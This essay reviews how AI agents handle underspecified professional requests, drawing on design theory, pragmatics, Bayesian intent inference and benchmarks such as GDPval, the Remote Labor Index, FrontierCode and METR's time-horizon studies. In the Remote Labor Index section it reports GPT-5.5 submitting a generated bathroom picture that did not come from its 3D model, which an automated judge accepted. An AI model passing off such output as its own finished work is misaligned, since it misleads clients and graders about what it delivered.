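# Ambiguous professional tasks and the problem of understanding what a user wants from an AI system

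## Requests, intentions and ill-structured problems

A request is underspecified when it does not settle what would count as a good result. When people describe professional work to an AI system in a sentence or two, the system has to fill in what they left out, and it may do careful, competent work on a task they never had in mind. Architects, planners and new employees faced this problem before AI systems did, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from philosophy, psychology and design research of the 1970s to 1990s.

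A user might ask an AI system to "prepare the quarterly report". In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for such a report before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Fiscal quarters follow the company's own accounting year. A retailer whose year starts in February closes its first quarter at the end of April, a month after the first calendar quarter ends, so the two reports would cover different sales. The request also doesn't specify who will read the report, what format it should take or where the figures should come from. A colleague who prepared the last report would probably know all of this without being told.

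The intent behind a request is what the person wants the work to achieve, including standards and limits they did not state. Here, the purpose might be to reassure a bank that the company can repay a loan. The person did not state this purpose in the request, though it would shape nearly every choice in the document.

### Models, agents and tests

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to input. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. To prepare the quarterly report, it might search a shared drive, query a sales database, fill in a spreadsheet and draft the commentary. The software around the model, called its harness, runs its tool calls and supplies its context (the text it has to work from at each step). The harness partly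 determines how underspecified a request is in practice, because it affects whether the agent can read last quarter's report or ask the user a question.

Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task in its engineering guidance as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt is a trial, and testers run several because outputs vary. Anthropic also warns there that agents change their surroundings as they work, so a mistake can spread and compound. For example, if an agent misreads "quarter" at the second step, the error ends up in every later table.

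A program can check a numerical answer, but a legal memo or a teaching plan needs a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring it. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,346 tasks from fields such as finance, law, medicine and education. Most of its rubrics have between 15 and 40 checkpoints, each of which an output either satisfies or fails, and experts weighted each checkpoint from 1 to 10. *Xpertbench* describes expert work as "inherently ill-structured", but its designers kept only prompts whose success criteria they could clearly define. A fair test more or less has to do this, but it means that somebody has already done part of the work of deciding what counts as success, which a real request would leave to the agent.

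### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Herbert Simon, 1973) lists the features of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, knows which moves are legal, and can express all the relevant knowledge in the same terms. If the problem involves the outside world, the solver's model of that world is accurate. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation. A problem is ill-structured to the extent that it lacks these features. In practice, this means the goal, the permitted steps and the test of success are not fixed in advance.

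Simon's closest example of a fully well-structured problem is finding a proof in formal logic, where a proof checker can accept or reject any candidate. He had reservations even about this example, because a clever prover may use an analogy that the original formulation did not contain.

An architect who designs a house has far less to go on. The client mentions the size of the family or the number of rooms, and a budget, which Simon remarks the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. Further conversation helps, but the goals remain "quite incompletely specified". The architect makes the problem more definite one piece at a time, dividing the house into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure into supports, roofing and utilities. On reaching each component, the architect recalls its requirements or looks them up in handbooks, and so is working on something fairly definite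 at any given moment. Simon describes the problem as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

The drawback of working this way is that the pieces interfere with one another. A later decision can undo an earlier one whose reasons the architect has forgotten. The finished design can violate a requirement that an earlier version satisfied, and some requirements never come to mind. Writing a quarterly report is much the same kind of problem. It includes well-structured tasks such as adding up a column of revenue, but deciding which revenue matters, to whom and in how much detail is ill structured.

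Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and saw no reason why AI would need fundamentally new methods to solve ill-structured ones. In his account, most problems in the world are ill-structured and become well-structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. A manager who gives an agent four words of instruction instead of three pages leaves much of that preparation to the agent.

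In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber, professors of design and of city planning at Berkeley, divided problems into "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves, and "wicked" ones, such as choosing the route of a freeway. A planner cannot build a freeway as a trial and then easily correct it. The people it affects will judge the route as better or worse by different standards, and none of them has the authority to declare it correct. The problem has no definite end point, so the planner stops when time, money or patience runs out.

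Rittel and Webber's first property of wicked problems matters most for requests. The information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind. A planner who treats poverty as a matter of skills will ask about schools, while one who treats it as a matter of health will ask about clinics. Listing every relevant question in advance would therefore require a list of every conceivable solution. If that is right, even thorough questioning at the start could not fully specify some tasks, because the person giving the instructions does not yet know the answers either.

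Most office work seems to fall somewhere between proving a theorem and planning a freeway. A quarterly report has to follow accounting rules and meet a deadline, and someone can usually revise a poor first draft. But the task has no natural stopping rule, and a finance director and a lender may disagree about whether the report is good.

### What a request can leave open

A request can fall short in two ways. It contains ambiguous information when its wording supports two or more reasonable readings, as "quarter" does. It has missing information when it omits a requirement, input or limit, as with the report's reader. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask useful questions, includes an example of each. A service agent that has to change "my reservation" for a customer with several bookings faces ambiguous wording. A travel assistant that has not been told whether the customer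 cares more about a low price or a flexible ticket lacks information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" only for missing information, while the broader sense of the word covers both.

Some gaps in a request are noticed sooner than others. If the request names no data source and the agent can find none, the work stops and the gap is obvious. If the request omits a rule that salary figures must stay out of the report, the agent still finishes and the report looks complete, so the gap can go unnoticed.

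Pu and colleagues sort the contents of a request under four headings, which Gulati and colleagues also use. The first two columns below follow their scheme and their examples of workplace requests; the third applies the scheme to the quarterly report.

| Part of the request | A request that leaves it open | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what to produce, and what counts as done | "Write the summary." | Is it meant to support a decision, satisfy a lender or keep a record? |
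| Inputs: the data, files or systems to use | "Use the latest dataset." | Do the figures come from the accounts or from the sales database? |
| Context: the local knowledge needed to interpret the words | "Send the report to the team." | Which quarter does this company mean, and who reads the report? |
| Constraints: rules, thresholds and limits | "Book a reasonable flight." | What format and length are acceptable, and which figures are confidential? |

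The headings partly overlap. For instance, knowing that the reader is a bank settles part of both the goal and the context.

A task can be hard without being underspecified. Suppose the manager asks for a reconciliation of 40,000 transactions in three currencies, names the files, the exchange rates and the layout, and states the tolerance for error. An agent may well fail at this, but more information from the manager would not help. A request is underspecified if the person's answer to a question would change what a good result looks like. If the agent would still fail with every answer in hand, the failure has another cause. To separate the two in their experiments, Pu and colleagues started with tasks on which agents had already shown reasonable competence with full instructions, then removed information, so that they could trace a drop in performance to what was missing.

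### Why people can leave so much unsaid

Leaving details out of a request is normal and mostly sensible. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a description fixing every detail of a picture might have to be as large as the picture. In their view, a good prompt states the essentials and leaves the rest implicit, and the mistake is to leave out the wrong things. Which details can be left out depends on the purpose. The wood of the table hardly matters in an image of a family at breakfast, but it does matter if the image is for a furniture catalogue.

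In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) explained how listeners fill such gaps. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation expect one another's contributions to suit its accepted purpose. Under its more specific maxims, speakers should say as much as the exchange needs and no more, say what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity. In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant, the driver infers that the garage may well be open and selling petrol, though the passer-by has not said so. Grice extended the idea to practical help. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

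On Grice's account, a hearer works out what a speaker meant from the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context of the remark, and background knowledge. The hearer also relies on both parties having all of this available and both knowing or assuming that they do. This last condition is the weakest when the request goes to an AI system. A model has the ordinary meanings and a great deal of general background, including the fact that companies keep fiscal years, but it may have no information about when a particular company's fiscal year begins. A manager who has said "the quarter" to colleagues for years may never notice that the phrase depends on knowing that date.

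Psychologists call this shared stock common ground. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, and describe how people keep it up to date. A contribution to a conversation consists of an utterance and evidence that the listener has understood it, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. Speakers look for enough evidence to satisfy "a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so they check a telephone number word for word but don't do the same for gossip. They also try to minimise the joint effort. Saying something rough and letting the listener query it often takes less effort than composing a flawless sentence, but it relies on the listener to ask when something is unclear.

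That reliance works poorly in typed messages. Clark and Brennan observe that taking turns requires more effort by email, so people try to do more within each turn, and the reader has to imagine a suitable context. Giving work to an agent is more like emailing than talking face to face. Evidence of understanding may also arrive very late. In conversation, a fitting reply comes within a second or so, but an agent's may be the finished report. If a well-formatted report covers the wrong three months, the misunderstanding may go unnoticed until somebody checks the dates.

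### The problem in symbols

A little notation keeps the parts of the problem apart. Write x for the request and θ (theta) for an intent the person might have. Before reading the request, the system has some expectation p(θ) about what people in this position want. Reading it produces a revised probability p(θ | x), "the probability of θ given x". Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, set out the revision with Bayes' rule:

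p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) × p(x | θ)

The last term is the probability that a person with intent θ would have written x. Grice's maxims are relevant to this term because what a person leaves out of a request is also evidence of their intent. Someone who wanted the report in Portuguese would probably have mentioned it, unless everyone in the office writes in Portuguese.

Let y be the output and U(y, θ) its worth to a person with intent θ. The system never observes θ directly, so the best it can do without further information is to choose the y with the highest average worth, weighting each intent by its probability:

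expected worth of y = Σ p(θ | x) × U(y, θ), summed over the possible intents

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.6 chance the manager means calendar quarters and a 0.4 chance the manager means fiscal ones. A report on the right quarter has a value of 1, and a report on the wrong one has a value of 0.1. The calendar report then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, against 0.46 for the fiscal report. A system that must choose between them should choose the calendar report, although four managers in ten would then receive something nearly useless. A slightly cluttered report that shows both periods, with a value of 0.8 to either manager, has a higher expected value than either guess, even though the system hasn't established what the manager meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the general point that maximising the reward does not reduce to discovering the intent.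 Asking the manager could do better still, depending on how much the answer would improve the result (its value of information) and how much trouble the question causes.

The formula also distinguishes two failures that look the same to an observer. When a request is underspecified, p(θ | x) is spread over intents that call for different outputs. In the case of the 40,000 transactions, nearly all the probability is on one θ, but the system still cannot produce a y that scores well.

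Assigning values to U is hard. Pranav M R and colleagues, who work with image generation, break a complete specification into separate details, give each a weight, and define the worth of an output as the weighted share of details it gets right. Scoring with a rubric works in a similar way. This is plausible for a picture but can mislead for the quarterly report. If the right period has a weight of 1.0, the right level of detail 0.6 and the right file format 0.4, a report on the wrong months can still get half the total score, even though the bank can't use it.

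No one can list all the intents a person might have, either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model generate a small set of candidate intents and score how well each fits the conversation, so an intent the model never generates receives no probability. The notation also assumes that θ already exists when the person types the request. That is surely true when the choice is between fiscal and calendar quarters, but part of θ takes shape during the work for the architect's client, or for a manager who won't know what the report should argue until after seeing a first draft.

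## How AI agents score on real professional work

When benchmark designers define success, they also decide how much of an ordinary request's vagueness remains in the test. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 take their tasks from working professionals, but they differ greatly in how much they leave for the agent to work out.

### GDPval and its shortened prompts

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks from their own work. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations. Each consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product that a professional made for it. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work from models and from the professional, spending over an hour per comparison on average. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best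 of the seven models, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. Agreement between experts who graded the same output averaged only 71%, so a single verdict is fairly noisy. The score is also for a 2025 model, so it is little guide to how current models perform.

The tasks were prepared in a way that left little ambiguity. At least three people reviewed each one, including someone from the same occupation who had to confirm that a colleague could complete it with the context provided. Graders later rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, 8% as underspecified and nearly 3% as overspecified. Well specified means that the instructions are as clear and detailed as professionals expect at work, which doesn't require them to settle every choice. Still, Patwardhan and colleagues call their tasks "precisely-specified and one-shot", because the prompt supplies the full context and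 the model can't exchange messages with anyone. They also left out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people, which is probably the source of much of the ambiguity in office work.

A separate experiment removed some of the context by rewriting the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens (the word fragments that models process). The shorter prompts left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and detailed instructions for formatting the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's outputs. The model did worse than with the full prompts, and its main difficulty was working out the context. The win rates are not comparable with the main results because this experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks.

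This is direct evidence that a shorter request can make professional work worse, since the model and the underlying jobs stayed the same. But the shorter prompts left out several kinds of information. A model can find a figure by opening the files and may already know a sensible method, but it can't discover a client's preferred layout unless the files contain an example. A lower grade could reflect poor searching, poor judgement or a preference that nobody could have guessed. Patwardhan and colleagues do not mention giving the same short prompts to professionals, who might have done worse too. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a current model may search the files much more thoroughly.

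### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) moved further from ordinary desk work in *Remote Labor Index*, collecting 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and audio production. They got most of the projects by paying freelancers for samples of past jobs, and each includes the brief, the input files and the finished deliverable. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare an agent's deliverable with the human one and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

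The share of projects on which the best agent reached that standard rose more than sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026. Manus had the best score in October 2025, at 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Before those results, no system on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, had passed 4.2%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

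Some of the rise came from the harness. In 2025 the agents that could operate a desktop had a default limit of one hour per session, and no run cost more than $30. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project and supplied a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable against the brief and sent it back for revision. The models mattered too, since GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% in a similar set-up, though with a smaller budget.

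Human evaluators remain necessary for these projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times as many as the humans did. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom. A judge had to open the agent's 3D model to discover that the picture did not come from it.

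The briefs are fuller than a typical first message from a client. The freelancers who supplied them had already finished the work, and Mazeika and colleagues asked them for clarifications or missing materials when needed. The researchers excluded work that requires interaction with a client, such as tutoring, and told the agents not to ask questions. For fewer than 20 projects, they gave evaluators special notes, such as to ignore extras in the human deliverable that the brief didn't mention.

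The choices the briefs still leave open are largely matters of taste. One brief is for an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company. The only input file is the voiceover, so the agent decides how every frame looks. This may matter less than it seems, because a reasonable client would accept many different looks, and the actual client, who may have had a particular one in mind, isn't the judge.

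### APEX-Agents

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could navigate a project's records. The researchers' company, Mercor, assembled teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers who worked on an invented assignment for five to ten days, with one expert playing the customer. Each team produced a "world" of emails, messages, spreadsheets and reports, averaging 166 files. Experts then wrote 480 tasks set in 33 of these worlds. A language model checked each output against a rubric of about four essential criteria, and the agent passed only if the output met them all. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%. Newer models have since replaced both.

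The requests are exact, although the worlds are cluttered. One request is for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the diluted earnings per share from financial statements of a stated date. This specifies the goal, the inputs and the rounding, but the agent still has to find the files, all of which are in the world. Before the test, experts who had not written the tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch, and the team corrected the minor faults they found in about one in ten. The agents' instructions ruled out asking for help or clarification.

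Each agent attempted each task eight times. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once but only 11.0% on all eight attempts. On the other 29%, it passed some attempts and failed others with the same request and files. This inconsistency could come from unreliable work or from guessing between two readings of a prompt, though prompts this explicit probably have few alternative readings.

### FrontierCode

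Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, deliberately left more unsaid in its tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 programming tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who decide which changes enter a project's code. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier coding benchmark, and come with the project's guidelines on testing and style. Lu and colleagues expect the agent to infer the maintainer's intent from the context a human contributor would have. The maintainers also wrote the rubrics, and marked some criteria as "blockers", which a change must meet for them to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

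In one task, the maintainer of a program wanted all its warning messages to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function correctly, but for warnings several lines long it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users of the program would see no difference until somebody changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, when the later lines would still print in the old place. The request said to use the function for every warning but didn't mention the later lines of long ones. A contributor who understood why the maintainer wanted the function would have known to include them.

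When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with tasks from more projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version, 1.1. The reference solutions in the new version change 89% more lines of code on average, and the grading is stricter about correctness, design and thoroughness, so the drop should not be attributed to harder inference about intent. Scores also depend on the harness, which can differ between models, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* records for the earlier version.

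Drawing on its experience building and deploying Devin, Cognition writes that models "struggle to infer user intent" and to respect unstated constraints. That experience deserves some weight, but the benchmark score doesn't measure either problem separately.

A short prompt makes a fair test only if a competent person could infer what it leaves out. In an audit of another coding benchmark, with about 730 tasks, OpenAI had experienced software engineers review the tasks that an automated check had flagged. The engineers judged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. Some prompts omitted requirements that hidden tests enforced and nobody could reasonably have inferred. When an agent fails a task for this reason, its score wrongly suggests a lack of skill. Lu and colleagues tried to guard against this by having each task's author write a valid alternative solution to see whether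 the rubric wrongly rejected it. Cognition's researchers also solved a random sample of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear.

### Why graders rejected the work

Graders' written reasons are more informative about causes than the scores are. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' explanations for preferring one deliverable to another and gave each explanation at most one label. Mazeika and colleagues examined roughly 400 evaluations and allowed several labels per deliverable, so their percentages add up to more than 100. The table sorts both sets of reasons under three headings that neither team used, and a few items could arguably go under more than one.

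| Kind of failure | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed requirements | Incomplete following of instructions, the most common reason for Claude, Gemini and Grok; ignored reference data | Incomplete work (35.7%), such as missing components or a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Poor workmanship | Formatting errors, the main reason for GPT-5; miscalculations and invented data | Poor quality (45.6%), such as childlike drawings; inconsistencies (14.8%), such as a house that changes between views |
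| Technical faults | Promised files that never arrived; wrong file formats | Corrupt or empty files and unusable formats (17.6%) |

Most of the failures in the top row were not caused by ambiguous instructions. A client who asks for eight minutes of video and receives eight seconds has made a clear request. Mazeika and colleagues have no category for reasonable misunderstandings of the brief, which suggests that evaluators seldom complained of them, although evaluators may have had little reason to look for subtler faults in work this poor.

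Many of the other failures were also unrelated to the particular request. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt, with no information about individual tasks, that told the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

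"Poor quality" is the hardest label to interpret, because intent includes standards that the person never stated. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. Claude Fable 5 made the substitution, but the Center for AI Safety judged the result unprofessional because of the crude, rounded prongs holding the stone. An evaluator could reasonably call that bad workmanship, but it is also a failure to meet an expectation that few clients would think to write down. The finished ring doesn't show whether the model would have made better prongs with a fuller brief or was unable to make them.

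### How much ambiguity could explain

GDPval's scores put a rough upper limit on the share of a model's losses that come from underspecified tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, and graders considered 8.3% of the tasks underspecified. Even if the model had lost every comparison on those tasks, they would account for less than a sixth of its losses. But this limit relies on professionals' judgement of which prompts are clear. A prompt that seems complete to an experienced nurse may be ambiguous to a model that lacks the nurse's knowledge of the ward.

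In 2025, Manus failed 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5.2 now completes 41.3% of them. If the briefs have not changed, at least about two-fifths of Manus's failures were on projects that an agent can now complete without more information from the client, so missing information did not make those projects impossible. Newer agents may have become better at inferring what clients want as well as at drawing and modelling, and the automation rate does not separate the two improvements. It also does not measure how much each cause contributes to the 58.7% of projects that Fable 5.2 still fails.

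These limits apply to requests that somebody has already clarified, and the share of failures due to ambiguity could be much larger for a manager's four-word message. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the graders stand in for the person who wanted the work. They can recognise a bad floor plan, but they wouldn't notice that a competent quarterly report covered the wrong quarter unless the task materials showed which quarter the company wanted. FrontierCode is closer to a real request because the maintainers of each project wrote the criteria for judging changes to it. Agents in APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index were instructed not to ask questions, so a low score there doesn't show whether an agent would have asked the right question or would never have noticed the gap.

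Task length is a rival explanation for agents' failures, but the benchmarks disagree about its effect. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the human had needed. Agents failed at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

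## Why long and loosely structured tasks lower success

Hours of human work are only a rough guide to how hard a job is for an agent, which may be why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree about the effect of length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the example of 1,000 separate maths problems of an hour each. They would take a person 1,000 hours, but a mistake in one wouldn't affect the rest, and METR would count them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. An agent can fail at work like this even when the request is clear.

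### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps, each step goes right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. Then:

probability of success = pⁿ

A job with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten, to 99.9% reliability, raises the job's success rate to about 90%.

The same formula applies to gaps in a request. If the quarterly report leaves ten choices open and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. A manager who checked any single choice would probably think the agent guessed well, even though about two in three reports would contain a wrong guess.

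The choices in a real task are rarely independent. Knowing that the reader is a bank helps an agent choose the period, level of detail and format. In the extreme case where one fact settles all ten choices, an agent with a 90% chance of inferring that fact has a 90% chance of getting all ten right.

Agents also notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine errors in ten, 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in METR's records of failed runs. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. However, half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early or submitting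 an answer without checking it.

To repair an error, an agent needs some sign that it has made one. A misplaced line of code usually produces an error message, but a report that covers calendar quarters when the manager wanted fiscal ones produces no such signal. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled to judge their own solutions when the task came with no tests or answer checker. Agents therefore probably fix far more mistakes in execution than wrong guesses about what the user wants.

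### Time horizons

Kwa and colleagues measured how AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer. They timed skilled people on 170 software and research tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025.

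The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50% success. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, they would be only about three times shorter. The wider gap means that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk would predict.

METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 were equally likely to fail every task of that length, it would have had mixed results on most of them. Something other than length must make some of these tasks much harder than others.

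### Repairs that depend on one another

One possible reason is the number of parts that have to work together. *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied this number by removing features from working web applications and having agents restore them. The agent can use a complete copy of the application in a browser but can't see its code. It edits a second copy with the features missing. A program then replays a recorded series of clicks and typing on the edited copy, and the agent passes only if the whole series works. The features build on one another. In a project-management application, for example, a user has to log in before creating a board, and create a board before adding cards. The written instructions are short, but the agent can find out how the missing features should behave by trying the complete copy.

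Kim and colleagues tested nine models on 300 tasks, each with one to eight missing features. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% with one missing feature to 64% with eight, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 96% to 32%. If Opus 5 had repaired each of eight features independently with 96% reliability, it would have succeeded 72% of the time, so compounding explains only part of its decline.

Some of the shortfall may come from the tasks themselves, because removing eight features leaves less surrounding code to work from, and the amount of code to restore grew slightly faster than the number of features. But the agents also spent less effort on each feature. When the number of missing features rose from one to eight, the steps they spent examining the complete copy fell from about 35 per feature to about 8, and the steps they spent checking their own version fell from about 28 per feature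 to 7.

Exploring too little was an even bigger problem when Kim and colleagues gave three models an almost empty project and asked them to rebuild the whole application. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the three, completed 49.2% of the multi-step workflows. Kim and colleagues also used it to sort 977 failures by cause. In 59.2% of them, the agent had never seen the relevant behaviour in the complete copy of the application, although it could have found it by clicking around. In another 27.9%, the agent had seen the behaviour but reproduced it incorrectly, for example by leaving cards in the wrong order after a user dragged one. Agents often checked that their application ran but didn't try the workflow that was broken.

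### Long inputs

Deeper tasks also give the model more text to read at each step, which could explain the decline by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. They separately asked the models to recite the facts word for word, to check that the models could still retrieve them. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

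Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 percentage points on school maths problems and nothing on a simple addition task, while Gemini 2.0's maths scores rose. Du and colleagues partly remedied the problem by having the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the maths score of Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7%.

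All of these models are now old, but Kim and colleagues made a similar check on their nine models from 2026. The typical prompt grew from 47,500 tokens with one missing feature to 107,500 with eight. Most of that growth had happened by the fourth feature, while success kept falling afterwards. They also grouped runs by average prompt length:

| Average prompt at each step | Success with one missing feature | With four | With eight |
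|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success falls steeply along every row, so longer prompts can't explain most of the decline. Prompt length seems to matter when one feature is missing, but hardly at all when eight are. Even the difference with one missing may be partly an effect of failure, since a struggling agent takes more steps and accumulates a longer record. Among runs of the same task, longer prompts went with slightly higher success. For current models, fitting the repairs together looks like a much bigger problem than prompt length, at least above 40,000 tokens. The comparison includes no shorter prompts, so it can't show whether these models lose accuracy before that point.

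### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also asked whether agents do worse on loosely structured work than its length would predict. Two contractors and a researcher checked METR's longer tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, and each task scored one point for every factor present. The factors are listed here in plainer words, under headings METR did not use.

| Area | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | Unstated requirements for the result to be useful; scoring rules left partly unexplained; scoring not fully automatic |
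| Feedback | No supplied way to check an answer; effects that are hard to trace to the agent's own actions |
| Cost of a mistake | A limited resource that the agent can use up; no easy way to start again; early mistakes that permanently lower the score; opponents who exploit weaknesses |
| Surroundings | A changing environment; coordination in real time; a need to gather information; an unusual constraint; a realistic task that nobody has simplified |
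| Changes to the agent | A need to modify its own tools or code; a need to improve its general abilities |

Kwa and colleagues controlled for length by comparing the success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its human completion time. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8 percentage points. This probably overstates the effect on other models, because the researchers chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time. The tasks were fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task they tested.

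The total score mixes two causes of failure. An agent may have to guess at unstated requirements because it is missing part of the user's intent, or it may be unable to undo a mistake even when it knows exactly what the user wants. Since both add a point, the 8-point figure can't be attributed to loose structure alone.

On tasks that take a person less than an hour, agents' success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, both in the messier half of the tasks and in the tidier half. Agents still did worse on the messier half, but there was no sign that progress there had slowed.

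Changes that make a task messier for people may not make it harder for a model. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that asked for a fact from "the AR report", gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the request. People took 53 minutes to find the answer, up from 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 had often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. This is a single task, but it suggests that a specific detail in a request can lower success if the agent takes it too literally.

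### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Automatic tests can miss much of what makes work usable. In METR's 2025 *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. METR staff had judged the task descriptions clear enough for the tasks to be completed without private knowledge. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

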